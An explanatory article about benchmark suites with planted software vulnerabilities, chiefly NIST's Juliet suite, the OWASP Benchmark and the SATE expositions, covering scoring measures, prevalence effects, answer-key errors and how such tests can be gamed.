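# Test suites with known vulnerabilities for grading security scanners and testers

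## How a test with known flaws works and how it is scored

A known-answer suite is a set of programs, or a single application, whose security flaws its makers have listed in advance. Anyone can run a security scanner (a program that searches other software for vulnerabilities) on the suite, or have a human tester examine it, and then check the findings against the list. Researchers, vendors and buyers have compared products this way for about two decades. According to *RealVuln* (2026), a comparison of scanners on real applications, researchers evaluating source-code scanners most often cite two suites. One is the Juliet Test Suite, a large set of small C, C++ and Java programs distributed by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The other is the OWASP Benchmark, a set of about 2,740 small Java web programs from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security.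 OWASP also hosts WebGoat and Juice Shop, whole web applications that people attack for practice.

Test suites with known flaws are needed because it is hard to judge a scanner by running it on one's own code. If the scanner reports nothing, either the code is safe or the scanner missed everything, and a company that doesn't know where its flaws are cannot tell which. If the scanner reports many findings, an engineer has to check each one, and the list still gives no hint of the flaws that are not on it. Running a rival product alongside helps a little, but it does not reveal flaws that both products miss. *Source Code Analysis Tool Evaluation*, a set of US National Security Agency (NSA) slides by Merced, lists the same difficulties with real source code, namely judging whether a finding is correct and identifying the errors that the tools did not find.

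A known-answer suite avoids this problem because its makers know in advance which code is vulnerable. They plant flaws in software or collect software whose flaws are already public. They also include decoys, code that looks vulnerable but is safe, to provoke false alarms. An answer key lists which cases are vulnerable, where the flaws are and what kind they are. When a scanner reports nothing for a case, the key shows whether it missed a flaw or correctly passed a decoy.

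### One flaw and four ways of looking for it

Take a web page that looks up a customer by name. The application builds a query in SQL, the standard language of databases, and in the flawed version it simply glues the visitor's input into the text of the query:

```java
String q = "SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'";
ResultSet r = connection.createStatement().executeQuery(q);
```

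A visitor who types `Smith` gets Smith's record. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` turns the condition into `name = '' OR '1'='1'`, which holds for every row, and gets the whole table. This is SQL injection. The fixed twin does the same job safely:

```java
PreparedStatement s =
    connection.prepareStatement("SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?");
s.setString(1, name);
ResultSet r = s.executeQuery();
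```

Here the database receives a query with a question mark in place of the name, and the name separately, so it treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name.

Small changes can make either version deceptive. Suppose a line just above the flawed query replaces the visitor's input with the fixed text `Smith`. Gluing text into the query is still bad practice, but visitors can no longer influence the query, so the case becomes a decoy. Conversely, *IDS00-J. Prevent SQL injection*, one of the Java coding rules from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), shows a prepared statement that remains open to attack because the programmer glued the input into it. A scanner that looked only for the word `prepareStatement` would pass it as safe.

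Static analysis, or static application security testing (SAST), searches source or compiled code for flaws without running it. On the customer page, a crude analyzer looks for query text joined to a variable. A better one traces the name from the web request through every assignment and function call to the query, and reports a flaw only if nothing on the way makes the name harmless. Developers can use static analysis before the application is finished. However, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) warn in *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities*, a survey of 246 static analyzers, that such tools may produce many false positives.

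Dynamic scanning (DAST) attacks the running application from outside and infers flaws from its responses. The scanner submits a name with a stray quotation mark and checks for a database error, or submits the string above and checks for a suspiciously long list of customers. It does not read the code, so it cannot identify the faulty line, and it cannot find flaws on pages it doesn't reach.

Interactive testing (IAST) uses instrumentation added to an application to watch it from inside while a person or a script exercises it. No attack is necessary. For example, when someone searches for Smith, the instrumentation can record that a value from the web request ended up in the text of a query. A NIST security control, which myctrl.tools' *SA-11(9) Interactive Application Security Testing* reproduces, describes the method as direct measurement of the running application, with access to its code,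 libraries and configuration.

In manual penetration testing, a person simulates a real attack, usually with some automated help. The tester might notice the injection, use it to read an administrator's password, and continue the attack from there. Hermann and colleagues call the practice costly and heavily dependent on the tester's expertise. They note that testers can find complex vulnerabilities but miss simple ones that an automated tool would catch systematically.

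The testing method limits which suites can be used. A static analyzer needs only code, but a dynamic scanner or a human attacker needs a running application that responds to requests.

### Marking the findings

For the flawed customer page, the answer key would list the file, the line and the type of flaw. The type usually comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue in which SQL injection is CWE-89. The decoy and the fixed twin also get entries, marked as safe.

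NSA's *CAS Static Analysis Tool Study Overview* describes a 2010 study of nine tools by the agency's Center for Assured Software. The staff ran each tool in its default configuration on artificial test cases and converted the output to a common format. They marked each report relevant to the test case as right or wrong, then recorded a miss for every flaw the tool had not reported. A program could do the scoring because the staff knew the position and type of every flawed and safe construct.

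Scoring is restricted to relevant reports because test programs can have defects that nobody planted. Black (2025) acknowledges in *The Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD)*, NIST's guide to its public collection of flawed programs, that the cases may contain extraneous weaknesses. A report of one is correct, but the answer key doesn't list it, so the marker has to set the report aside.

Whoever writes the key also has the harder task of deciding what counts as a flaw. Black uses "weakness" for a defect that may or may not lead to a vulnerability, and "vulnerability" for something that an attacker could exploit or an accident could trigger. The careless gluing in the decoy with the fixed name is a weakness but not a vulnerability. Some vendors of static analyzers think their tools should report such code, but OWASP counts the report as a false positive unless the tool marks it as different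 from an exploitable flaw. The key therefore contains judgments as well as facts, and a tool can lose marks because its vendor disagrees with those judgments.

Once the key has settled these matters, every case ends in one of four ways:

- a true positive (TP): the case is flawed and the tool reports it;
- a false negative (FN): the case is flawed and the tool misses it;
- a false positive (FP): the case is safe and the tool reports it;
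- a true negative (TN): the case is safe and the tool stays silent.

### Five measures

Suppose a suite has 1,000 flawed cases and 1,000 safe ones, each a fixed version of a different flawed case. A scanner reports 850 of the flawed cases and 200 of the safe ones. That gives 850 true positives, 150 false negatives, 200 false positives and 800 true negatives.

Recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of the real flaws that the tool finds:

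recall = TP / (TP + FN) = 850 / 1,000 = 85%

The false positive rate is the share of the safe cases that the tool wrongly reports:

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 200 / 1,000 = 20%

Precision is the share of the tool's reports that is correct:

precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 850 / 1,050 = 81%

The Youden index, a long-established measure of the accuracy of medical tests, combines recall and the false positive rate in one number:

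Youden index = recall − false positive rate = 85% − 20% = 65%

The OWASP Benchmark calculates a tool's overall score by subtracting its false positive rate from its recall, so a tool with 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate scores 93 out of 100. OWASP plots this on a chart with the false positive rate along the bottom and recall up the side. A tool that only guesses lands somewhere on the diagonal where the two rates are equal, and the score is a tool's vertical distance from that line. A tool that flags a larger share of the safe cases than of the flawed ones falls below the diagonal and scores less than zero.

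The discrimination rate looks at each flaw together with its safe version:

discrimination rate = (flaws that the tool reports while staying silent on the fixed twin) / (all flaws)

The four counts are not enough to calculate this rate, because it depends on where the false alarms fall. If all 200 fall on the twins of flaws that the scanner found, 650 clean pairs are left and the rate is 65%. If as many as possible fall on the twins of flaws that it missed, the rate is 80%. The lower figure is probably closer to what happens in practice, since the feature that triggers a report in the flawed version often remains in the fixed one. A tool that reports every database query would find the flaw on the customer page but also report the twin, so it would get no credit for the pair on this measure.

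Tools with no skill at all show what each measure is good for. On the same half-flawed suite they come out as follows:

| Tool | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | Youden index | Discrimination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| Reports nothing | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% |
| Flips a coin for each case | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% |
| The example scanner | 85% | 20% | 81% | 65 | 65–80% |

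A tool that flags everything has perfect recall, and a tool that reports nothing has a perfect false positive rate. The Youden index is useful because it gives both tools a zero, as well as a tool that guesses by coin flip. The coin-flipping tool has a one in four chance of getting both halves of a pair right, so a discrimination rate of 25% on this suite is no better than chance.

The Youden index can give the same score to tools that make very different errors. The example scanner scores 65, but so does a tool that finds 65% of the flaws with no false alarms, and so does one that finds every flaw but wrongly flags 35% of the safe cases. A team with an hour a week for security would probably prefer the tool with no false alarms, while a team guarding a payment system would probably prefer the one that finds every flaw.

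### Why half-flawed suites flatter tools

Prevalence is the share of tested places that are flawed, which is 50% in the example. Of the five measures, only precision changes when prevalence changes and all else stays the same. In other software with 2,000 comparable places, 100 of them (5%) flawed, the scanner would find 85 of the flaws with the same 85% recall. With the same 20% false positive rate, it would also raise false alarms on 380 of the 1,900 safe places. The engineers would get 465 reports, 85 of them correct, so precision would drop from 81% to 18%.

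The general formula, with p for prevalence, is:

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

The scanner is no worse than before, and its Youden index is still 65, but at 5% prevalence more than four in five of its reports are wrong, compared with about one in five on the suite. For half its reports to be right at that prevalence, a tool with 85% recall would need a false positive rate of about 4.5%. The tool that flags everything has a precision equal to the prevalence, so its precision falls from 50% to 5%.

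NSA saw this difficulty in its own test cases. Each flaw came with only one or two safe constructs, while in natural code, according to the agency's slides, safe constructs are likely much more common than flaws. The slides give the figures for a tool as simple as `grep`, the Unix text-search command: recall of 1, precision of 0.5 and an F-score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.67. That F-score is high for a tool that cannot tell a flaw from its correction, and at 5% prevalence it would be about 0.10. The agency therefore also used the discrimination rate, on which the text-search tool scores zero because it always reports both the flawed and the corrected version.

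The 5% figure is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true prevalence of vulnerabilities in software generally, partly because there is no agreed unit to count. A suite has a fixed number of safe cases, but in an ordinary program the number depends on whether one counts lines, functions or database queries, and the false positive rate changes with it. A buyer can work out a tool's precision on real code by having its reports checked by hand, but calculating the false positive rate also requires deciding what counts as a safe case.

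Decoys are harder than ordinary safe code, so a tool's false positive rate is often lower in use than on the suite, but this helps less than it seems to. Suppose the 2,000-case suite gained another 1,000 safe cases so plain that no tool would report them. The example scanner's false positive rate would fall from 20% to 10% and its Youden index would rise from 65 to 75, but it would produce the same 1,050 reports with the same precision. How noisy a tool is in use depends on the number of safe places that look flawed for each real flaw. In a half-flawed suite, that number is one. If it is nineteen in a company's code, which is what 5% prevalence means here, the scanner's precision there will be 18%.

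Prevalence does not affect recall or the Youden index, but the choice of test cases still does. NSA notes that its cases represented all flaws equally, regardless of how common each is in natural code. A tool that is excellent at finding a rare type of flaw and poor at finding a common one could therefore score well on the suite but perform badly on real software. NSA calculated its statistics separately for each class of weakness, and these figures are more useful than a total to a buyer who knows what kind of software the tool will scan.

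### Realistic code, known flaws, and enough of both

A score predicts how a tool will do on other software only if the suite resembles that software. Black gives three attributes that make a collection of test programs useful. The code should be similar to production code. The location and type of every bug should be known. And the collection should contain many varied, representative bugs, in many code constructs and contexts, so that results give some indication of how a method performs in general.

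None of the common kinds of suite has all three. Ordinary open-source software is realistic and plentiful, but, as with the buyer's own code, nobody knows all of its bugs. Without a complete answer key, nobody can calculate recall.

Synthetic programs, which are written or generated for testing, can be produced in any quantity with a full key, but Black concedes that the code in suites such as Juliet is far from what people usually write. The customer page above is also unrealistic, because its flaw takes up two lines, whereas in a real application the name might pass through a dozen files and a framework before it reaches the query. According to *RealVuln*, the short, self-contained cases in Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark let tools that match patterns score well without following data between files. A good score on them is evidence that a tool can recognize a type of flaw, but much weaker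 evidence that it would find one in a large program. A bad score is more informative, since a tool that misses the two-line version is unlikely to do better when the flaw is spread over a dozen files.

The remaining option is production code with flaws from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list (CVE), a public record of specific vulnerabilities found in real products. Such code is realistic and its listed flaws are known, though it may also contain undiscovered ones. The drawback is that there are few cases. For one of NIST's tool comparisons, staff traced 228 reported vulnerabilities back to the source code of programs such as Chrome, Wireshark and WordPress. By comparison, NSA had 59,125 artificial test cases in 2010.

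A test suite needs many flaws because small samples give unreliable scores. If a tool finds 17 of 20 flaws, its recall is 85%, with a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Another tool with 75% recall found only two fewer. With 1,000 independent flaws, the standard error is about one point. That figure depends on the flaws being independent, though. The 59,125 cases covered 1,959 types of flaw, many of them wrapped in various patterns of data and control flow, and a tool that misses a flaw in its simplest form will probably miss the wrapped versions too. In academic work, Hermann and colleagues found that evaluations of the analyzers they surveyed relied on custom benchmarks too small for a robust assessment.

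NIST has tried to combine realistic code, an answer key and thousands of variants by injecting bugs into production programs. Its collection has 7,770 such cases, made under a US intelligence research programme from a small number of full-sized applications. However, Black reports that the inserted snippets were not connected to the control and data flow of the host programs, and that the resulting weaknesses did not represent the mistakes of real programmers.

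## The Juliet suites and NIST's reference dataset

Juliet began as test material for NSA's own studies of static analyzers. The agency's Center for Assured Software wrote the 59,125 artificial cases mentioned above and released them publicly in December 2010 as the first version of the Juliet Test Suite.

The center had tried real programs first. NSA's *Juliet Test Suite v1.2 for C/C++* (2012), a user guide, explains why the center switched to artificial ones. Every report had to be checked, there was no way to list the flaws that all the tools had missed, and even comparing two tools was hard. Many flaws have a source, where untrusted data enters the program, and a sink, where the program uses that data dangerously. One tool may report the source and another the sink, so if three sources lead to one sink, they may report different numbers of flaws. Testers also can't choose which flaws a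 real program contains. If a flaw sits in very tangled code, a tool that usually finds that type may miss it, and the tester learns little about the tool. The center considered planting flaws in real programs, but expected such studies to be too complex and to cover fewer constructs than it wanted.

NSA accepts that its test cases, being simple, may make tools look better than they are. Conversely, a tool that does poorly on the suite may do well on natural code, for instance because the flaws it finds are the common ones.

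A program called the Test Case Template Engine generated most of the cases. NSA's staff gave it a file containing a flaw, and it produced versions of that flaw with different surrounding code. Version 1.2 of the suite contains 61,387 cases covering 1,617 types of flaw in C and C++, an average of about 38 per type. The staff wrote cases by hand for flaws the engine could not handle, and only in their simplest form.

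| Version | Released | C/C++ cases | Java cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | December 2010 | 45,324 | 13,801 |
| 1.1 | 2011 | 57,099 | 23,957 |
| 1.2 | May 2013 | 61,387 | 25,477 |
| 1.3 | October 2017 | 64,099 | 28,886 |

The first version covered 116 CWEs in C and C++ and 106 in Java. *The Juliet 1.1 C/C++ and Java Test Suite* (Boland and Black, 2012) counts 181 across both parts. NIST's staff produced version 1.3, and most of its new cases cover integer overflows caused by `i++`, one of the most common expressions in C and Java, or by `++i`, `i--` or `--i`. The staff noticed that the suite had no such overflows while tracking down a bug in a project that used Juliet. They added 6,140 cases. NSA later contributed a C# suite of 28,881 cases covering 105 CWEs.

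Some important flaws do not fit the Juliet format. When NSA compared the C and C++ cases with a 2011 list of the 25 most dangerous software errors, the suite covered 11, and the Java suite covered another four. The other ten, which include missing authentication and missing authorization, were design issues that could not be reduced to a short function paired with a safe version. A Juliet score therefore does not measure whether a tool notices that a page lacks a permission check.

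### One test case taken apart

A C `int` usually holds whole numbers up to 2,147,483,647, a limit that C programs call `INT_MAX`. If a program adds one to that number, the result does not fit, and the program typically carries on with a large negative number instead. This is integer overflow, CWE-190. One of Juliet's simplest cases reads a number from the user and adds one to it. Its flawed function looks like this, slightly shortened:

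```c
void CWE190_Integer_Overflow__int_fscanf_add_01_bad()
{
    int data = 0;
    /* POTENTIAL FLAW: ... */
    fscanf(stdin, "%d", &data);
    /* POTENTIAL FLAW: ... */
    int result = data + 1;
    printIntLine(result);
}
```

The same file contains two safe functions:

```c
static void goodG2B()
{
    /* FIX: ... */
    int data = 2;
    int result = data + 1;
    printIntLine(result);
}

static void goodB2G()
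{
    int data = 0;
    fscanf(stdin, "%d", &data);
    /* FIX: ... */
    if (data < INT_MAX)
    {
        int result = data + 1;
        printIntLine(result);
    }
}
```

`G2B` stands for a good source feeding a bad sink. The addition is still unchecked, but the number is always 2. `B2G` stands for a bad source feeding a good sink. The user can type anything, but the program checks the number before adding to it. A tool that reports every unchecked addition raises a false alarm on `goodG2B`. A tool that reports every addition reached by user input passes `goodG2B` but raises a false alarm on `goodB2G`. To pass both, a tool has to trace where the number came from and account for the comparison with `INT_MAX`.

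The file name, `CWE190_Integer_Overflow__int_fscanf_add_01.c`, gives the CWE number and title, then the kind of flaw (an `int`, read with `fscanf`, in an addition), then a two-digit number for the surrounding code. Function names also follow rules, so that a program can score a tool's reports. A report of the target type of flaw is a true positive in a function with "bad" in its name and a false positive in one with "good". NSA put the printing into shared support functions such as `printIntLine` so that tools would not report every test case for careless logging.

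The number 01 marks the plain version of a flaw. Another 47 variants, numbered up to 84 with gaps, put the same flaw into harder code. Those below 31 complicate the order in which the program runs its instructions, and those from 31 upward complicate the path that the data takes:

| Variant | What surrounds the flaw |
|---|---|
| 01 | nothing |
| 03 | a condition that is always true, `if(5==5)` |
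| 12 | a condition that may turn out true or false when the program runs |
| 31 | the data is copied to another variable in the same function |
| 41 | one function passes the data to another in the same file |
| 54 | the data passes through five functions in five files |
| 74 | the data travels to another file inside a hash map |
| 84 | an object receives the data when created and uses it when destroyed |

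The numbered variants are the most useful part of Juliet's design for comparing tools. If an analyzer finds an overflow in variants 01 to 45 but misses it from 51 on, it probably does not follow data from one file to another. A single recall figure for the whole suite hides that difference and also includes flaws that have no harder variants. Even the hardest variants are small, though. Black's 2019 NIST slides, *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, put a typical C case at about 200 lines.

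### Clues that give the answer away

Juliet's naming rules make it easy to mark but also easy to cheat on. A short script could read the CWE number from each file name and report every function with "bad" in its name. Without analysing the code, it would find nearly all the planted flaws, raise no false alarms on the safe versions and have a discrimination rate close to 100%. NSA's guide includes search patterns that match the names. A script could also use the comments beginning `FLAW` and `FIX`, or the header of a generated file, which describes the bad source, the good source and the flow variant.

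An ordinary analyzer gains nothing from these labels, because it discards comments and treats a function's name as arbitrary. Clues in the code itself are a more serious problem. Black (2018), in *Juliet 1.3 Test Suite*, NIST's account of the changes in that version, calls one of them the most widespread and challenging issue in the suite. In thousands of cases, the "safe" code removes the flaw by replacing the input with a fixed value, such as the number 2 in `goodG2B` or the word "foo" in cases under nineteen CWEs. A real repair would keep the user's input and check it, but a tool can mark this code as safe simply because the input is a constant, without recognizing any such check. Black credits Damien Cupif, a colleague at NIST, with observing that these pseudo-fixes tend to invalidate discrimination rates. A buyer who sees a high discrimination rate on Juliet should therefore ask for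 separate results on the `goodB2G` functions, where the repair is more like a real one.

There appears to be no documented case of a commercial analyzer reading Juliet's labels or recognizing its files. *The Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, a 2015 post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, argues that this would be the obvious easy way to pass a NIST exercise that required analyzers to make no errors on Juliet. An analyzer could detect the suite's known problems by pattern, and NIST could prevent this only by changing the cases regularly. The post doesn't name any vendor that did this, but NIST took the incentive seriously. Black wrote in 2018 that there was no plan for a version 1.4 and that NSA intended to generate a custom suite for each user, partly to make it less worthwhile to write a tool around an unchanging test.

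Machine-learning tools can pick up the clues without anyone intending it. Black's 2025 NIST guide to the dataset urges great care in training on Juliet, citing a 2023 master's thesis by Nascimento. Nascimento argued that a model trained on the suite may classify functions by their names instead of learning what a vulnerability looks like. The cases are also so alike in structure that they may be less varied than they appear. If so, a model tested on cases held back from its training would see near-copies of what it had already learned. A tester can check whether a tool relies on labels by renaming the functions and files, deleting the comments, and seeing whether the score drops, but this would not help with the repeated structure.

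### Errors in the answer key

For version 1.2, NSA reviewed Juliet's cases and withdrew as invalid those for seven CWEs in C and C++ and eight in Java. Users then reported many more mistakes. Black's account of version 1.3 gives two figures for the systematic problems fixed, about fourteen and about two dozen. The repairs changed 21,552 files.

Some cases lacked the flaw they were meant to contain. The 4,800 command injection cases in C and C++ were supposed to let an attacker add a command to one that the program runs. On Unix systems the attacker's command never ran, because the program called the shell in a way that made it look for a script file named `ls`. Another 96 cases were meant to overflow a block of memory. The program measured a string wrongly and reserved too little space, as intended, but then copied only as many bytes as it had reserved, so nothing overflowed. To get a perfect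 score for buffer overflows on version 1.2, a tool would have had to report those 96 overflows, even though none of them could happen.

Some of the supposedly safe code also had flaws. Several hundred "good" functions checked a number before squaring it, but the check could let through the most negative integer, whose square overflows. In 294 files, a programmer had apparently meant to set both halves of a data structure to zero but set the first half twice, leaving the second with unpredictable contents. A tool that correctly reported these flaws could be marked down for a false positive.

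NIST discovered that last mistake while investigating warnings from a tool that its staff had thought were wrong. The tool was taking part in the exercise that The Shape of Code had criticized, a track of NIST's Static Analysis Tool Exposition for sound analyzers, which reason mathematically about everything a program could do. One of these is Frama-C, which analyzes C programs. Maroneze (2018), a member of the Frama-C team, explains that on Juliet it should find every piece of bad code for the flaws it handles, although it may also report some good code as bad. NIST disqualified a sound tool for even one incorrect finding, so when such a tool's findings differed from the answer key, somebody had to work out which was wrong. Maroneze (2019) reports in *SATE VI Workshop* that Frama-C's first run, in the fifth exposition, found hundreds of errors in the test material.

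Frama-C also stopped wherever a program's behaviour became undefined, because C allows anything to happen after that point. Thousands of cases requested memory and used it without checking that the request had succeeded, which halted the analysis. For version 1.3, NIST added the missing check to 11,619 files and rewrote a faulty random-number routine that had made the behaviour of 3,440 cases undefined.

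Many errors remained. Black lists thousands of minor memory leaks, which NIST left alone because automatic repairs might have introduced worse bugs. The machine-readable key also omitted thousands of stretches of dead code (code that can never run) and hundreds of intentional integer overflows. In April 2018, six months after the release, Maroneze reported two more groups of errors. In 432 files the safe code still had a faulty range check, and all 80 cases of one weakness, CWE-843, used a variable after its memory had expired. The Shape of Code had published an example of the same expired variable in June 2013 and noted that a high-quality tool would report it in code classed as good and so seem to fail. NIST had fixed the same mistake in another weakness's cases for version 1.3 but missed it in the CWE-843 cases.

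The next exposition tested version 1.3 with Frama-C and Astrée, a commercial sound analyzer. NIST concluded that the tools' output had exposed several more systematic mistakes in the programs and thousands in the manifest, the file that lists the position and type of each known bug. The manifest's errors matter most to people who grade tools by line number. Grading by function name can avoid them, but not the errors in the programs. With either method, the mistakes lower scores most for tools precise enough to detect mislabeled cases, so small differences between good tools on Juliet mean little unless someone has checked the disputed cases.

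The C# suite has similar trouble. Sonar, a company that sells static analyzers, worked through it in 2023 to build its own list of correct findings. *Juliet C# Benchmark and the SecureString case*, by Sonar researcher Ferry, describes cases that are supposed to write a secret to a file without protection. An analyzer usually cannot tell which data are secret, but these programs put the text into a `SecureString`, a Microsoft type for confidential text, which gives the analyzer a hint. The program then calls `ToString()` on it and saves the result. Ferry ran the program and found that the file contained only the words `System.Security.SecureString`, not the secret, because the type has no text conversion of its own and `ToString()` therefore returns its name.

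Sonar therefore removed every case for CWE-313, 314, 315 and 319, which concern the storage or transmission of sensitive data, from its list and from its precision score. Ferry also faults the C# command injection cases, which rest on a misunderstanding of a system function and never run correctly. A vendor has an obvious interest in dropping cases that its product fails, but anyone can check the `SecureString` complaint by running the program. Ferry's reasoning is also sound, and a tool that reported the leak would be raising a false alarm. Because Sonar now scores itself against a list it has edited, its Juliet score is comparable with a rival's only if the rival has left out the same cases.

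### The rest of the dataset

Juliet is part of the Software Assurance Reference Dataset (SARD), which NIST started in 2005. Black's guide of January 2025 gives SARD's size as more than 450,000 programs in C, C++, Java, PHP and C#, covering over 150 classes of weakness. A handful of generators produced nearly all of these programs. A single suite of generated PHP programs, which Schuckert and colleagues made to test how tools follow data, accounts for 248,592. Under NIST's direction, students at TELECOM Nancy, a French engineering school, built generators that produced another 42,212 cases in PHP and 32,003 in C#. Together with the Juliet suites, these make about 445,000.

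The hand-made material is small but more varied. MIT Lincoln Laboratory wrote 291 C programs in four versions each, one safe and three that write just outside, moderately outside or far outside a block of memory. It also extracted 14 pieces from widely used internet programs such as Sendmail, each with a real, exploitable overflow, and supplied repaired versions. Toyota's InfoTechnology Center contributed 100 cases containing 685 pairs of flawed and fixed functions. Some donors sold analyzers. Fortify contributed 112 C programs, and Klocwork contributed 41 cases from the suite it used to test its own analyzer, which presumably did well on them before they were shared.

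Over 170 entries are complete production programs. Another 7,770 are the programs with injected bugs described earlier. They come from STONESOUP, a project of the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity. Its first phase produced about 450 small C and Java programs. Its third phase injected variants of 25 classes of weakness into 16 widely used programs, including PostgreSQL, OpenSSL and the network analyzer Wireshark, to produce 4,582 cases in C and 3,188 in Java. Each case includes inputs that trigger the flaw and inputs that do not, so a tester can demonstrate that the flaw is real, which is not possible with many Juliet cases.

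NIST found these flaws unrepresentative because they have no connection to the host program's data or logic, and it calls the inserted snippets "cysts". A real bug in PostgreSQL might arise because one function relies on a property of a query that another function, written years later, no longer guarantees. A tool has to analyze PostgreSQL's own logic to find that bug, but to find a cyst it only has to process PostgreSQL's code without failing and then recognize something much closer to a Juliet case. STONESOUP is therefore a reasonable test of whether a tool can handle large programs, but a weak test of whether it would find the mistakes that programmers make in them. NIST later injected its own bugs for the sixth exposition, with different degrees of automation, and found that their quality tended to fall as automation increased.

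The quality of the entries varies, and NIST has not checked them all. It first planned to assess every case thoroughly before marking it "accepted", but staff were scarce and found that certifying a case was rarely worth the extra work. New entries start as "candidates", which means nobody has reviewed them thoroughly yet.

### Cases that never change

NIST never removes or alters a case in the dataset. If someone finds a serious mistake, NIST marks the case "deprecated" and adds a corrected version beside it. A researcher can therefore cite test case 1552, and others can retrieve the same code years later to repeat the experiment. Vendors' products change every few months, and fixed test cases ensure that a rise in a tool's score between releases isn't due to a change in the test.

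The rule also preserves mistakes. NIST marks *Juliet C/C++ 1.2 Test suite #84* as deprecated but still offers all 61,387 cases for download, including the command injections that do not work on Unix. Two published Juliet scores may come from different versions, so a buyer comparing them needs to know which version and whose answer key the testers used for each.

The answers are also permanently public. The suites are in the public domain, NIST's website describes the good and bad code in each case, and anyone can download a manifest of more than a gigabyte that lists the types and locations of flaws across the whole dataset. Vendors can work on the same cases indefinitely, and language models may have memorized them in training. New versions could reduce this problem, but they have been slow to arrive. Black's 2019 slides mentioned a "Juliet 2.0" in development, but his January 2025 guide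 still lists version 1.3, released in 2017, as the latest.

Generating new test cases is the more practical remedy. NIST and its partners have kept improving the generator that began at TELECOM Nancy, and its third version can also produce Python programs. A buyer who generated a private suite would have programs that no vendor had seen. But those programs would still come from known templates, so a tool tuned to the templates would keep much of its advantage.

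## NIST's comparison of planted and real flaws

A Juliet score would be more useful to buyers if it predicted how well a tool finds programmers' real mistakes. The best evidence on whether it does comes from the Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), in which NIST has tried the same analyzers on both planted and real flaws. NIST has held six expositions since 2008.

### How an exposition works

For each Static Analysis Tool Exposition (SATE), NIST releases a set of programs. Toolmakers run their own analyzers on them and send back the output, NIST's staff mark it, and everyone discusses the results at a workshop. *SATE VI Report* (Delaitre, Black and colleagues, 2023) reports nine participants in 2008 and 17 in the sixth exposition.

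The first exposition used ordinary open-source programs, and nobody knew where all their flaws were. From the second exposition on, NIST staff drew 30 warnings from each tool's output, favouring the more severe ones, and judged whether each was correct. This estimates precision but not recall. Later expositions added programs with CVEs, each in an older vulnerable version and a newer fixed one. The fourth added Juliet, for which a program can mark the warnings, but staff still had to mark the rest by hand. De Oliveira, Fong and Black (2017), in *Impact of Code Complexity On Software Analysis*, report that the first five expositions produced almost 4 million warnings. NIST's staff spent many person-years on them and judged only thousands.

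NIST publishes the names of the participants, who in the sixth exposition included Checkmarx, Coverity and Fortify, but it replaces them with randomly assigned letters in the results. The letters apply only within one report, so Tool B in the fifth exposition may not be Tool B in the sixth. Delaitre and colleagues also warn readers not to rate or choose tools by the results, because the choice of test programs can greatly influence the results and because developers use the tools differently in practice. Several toolmakers told NIST informally that current and prospective customers had demanded that they take part, although the published results don't show customers how well a particular vendor's tool did.

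Anonymity also reduces the incentive to tune a product to the test, since a vendor gets no public credit for a good result. Otherwise, NIST relied largely on trust. Before the sixth exposition, it announced that it would mark only certain buffer and pointer errors in Wireshark, and it gave participants both the flawed and the fixed version of the program. Anyone who compared the two line by line could have located most of the flaws that counted. Juliet's answers were also public. There is no sign that any toolmaker exploited this, and the scores were so low that few can have done so. Participants could configure their tools for the test programs, although NIST thought that some had lacked the time.

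### The fifth exposition

Fourteen toolmakers ran their tools for the fifth exposition in 2013, and NIST published its full report in 2018. *Evaluating Bug Finders*, a paper on the exposition, explains that NIST combined several kinds of test material because no single kind was good enough for every measure. The material consisted of Juliet 1.2, production programs in which staff checked whether the tools' warnings were correct, and programs with known CVEs.

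The tools missed most of the real flaws. Wireshark had 84 known CVEs, and the best tools found 12 of them. Asterisk, an open-source telephone system, had 14, and no tool found more than three.

Some tools look for only a few types of flaw, and ordinary recall penalizes them for missing the others. NIST therefore also calculated applicable recall, which counts only flaws of the types that a tool can find:

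applicable recall = flaws found / all flaws of the types the tool covers

If a suite has 1,000 flaws, 400 of them of types that a tool covers, and the tool finds 100, its recall is 10% and its applicable recall is 25%. Applicable recall is fairer to a specialized tool, but it leaves out the flaw types the tool doesn't cover, so a buyer needs both figures.

NIST's summary of applicable recall makes it possible to compare the same tool on planted and real flaws:

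| Tool | Language | Planted flaws (Juliet) | Real flaws (CVEs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | C/C++ | 25% | 6% |
| E | C/C++ | 19% | 1% |
| M | Java | 78% | 0% |
| L | Java | 73% | 95% |

The two C tools did badly on Juliet and far worse on real programs, though Tool B stayed ahead of Tool E. Of the two Java tools, Tool M scored five points higher than Tool L on planted flaws, but it found none of the real flaws it should have been able to find, while Tool L found nearly all of them. A buyer choosing between the Java tools would have been misled by their Juliet results. Because NIST withheld the products' names, outsiders cannot investigate the cause of the reversal.

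Precision fell as well. On Juliet, an average of 84% of the C tools' warnings were correct, compared with 31% on production code.

### Why the results differ

The lower prevalence of flaws in real code could account for the whole fall in precision from 84% to 31%. Juliet has roughly one flawed case for each safe one, so a precision of 84% means that a tool is about five times as likely to report a flawed place as a safe one. If that held in code where about 8% of the comparable places were flawed, the tool's precision would be 31%, and real code may well have fewer flaws than that. The drop is therefore no evidence that the tools analyze production code less well, although they may.

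The code around the flaw is a more likely cause of the fall in recall than prevalence, which cannot explain it because recall depends only on the flawed places. De Oliveira and colleagues illustrate this with a program that stores the letter C in a variable and immediately overwrites it with Z, without ever using the first value. Any decent checker detects this flaw. They then put each assignment inside a condition that is always true and add a print statement that can never run. The program behaves the same way, but a simple tool may treat the first value as printed and report nothing.

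Such additions don't in theory affect whether a flaw exists, but they can make an analyzer miss it. An analyzer has limited time and memory, so it summarizes or ignores some of the code, and each addition raises the chance that it discards something it needed. Juliet usually adds only one such complication to a flaw, while production code combines several.

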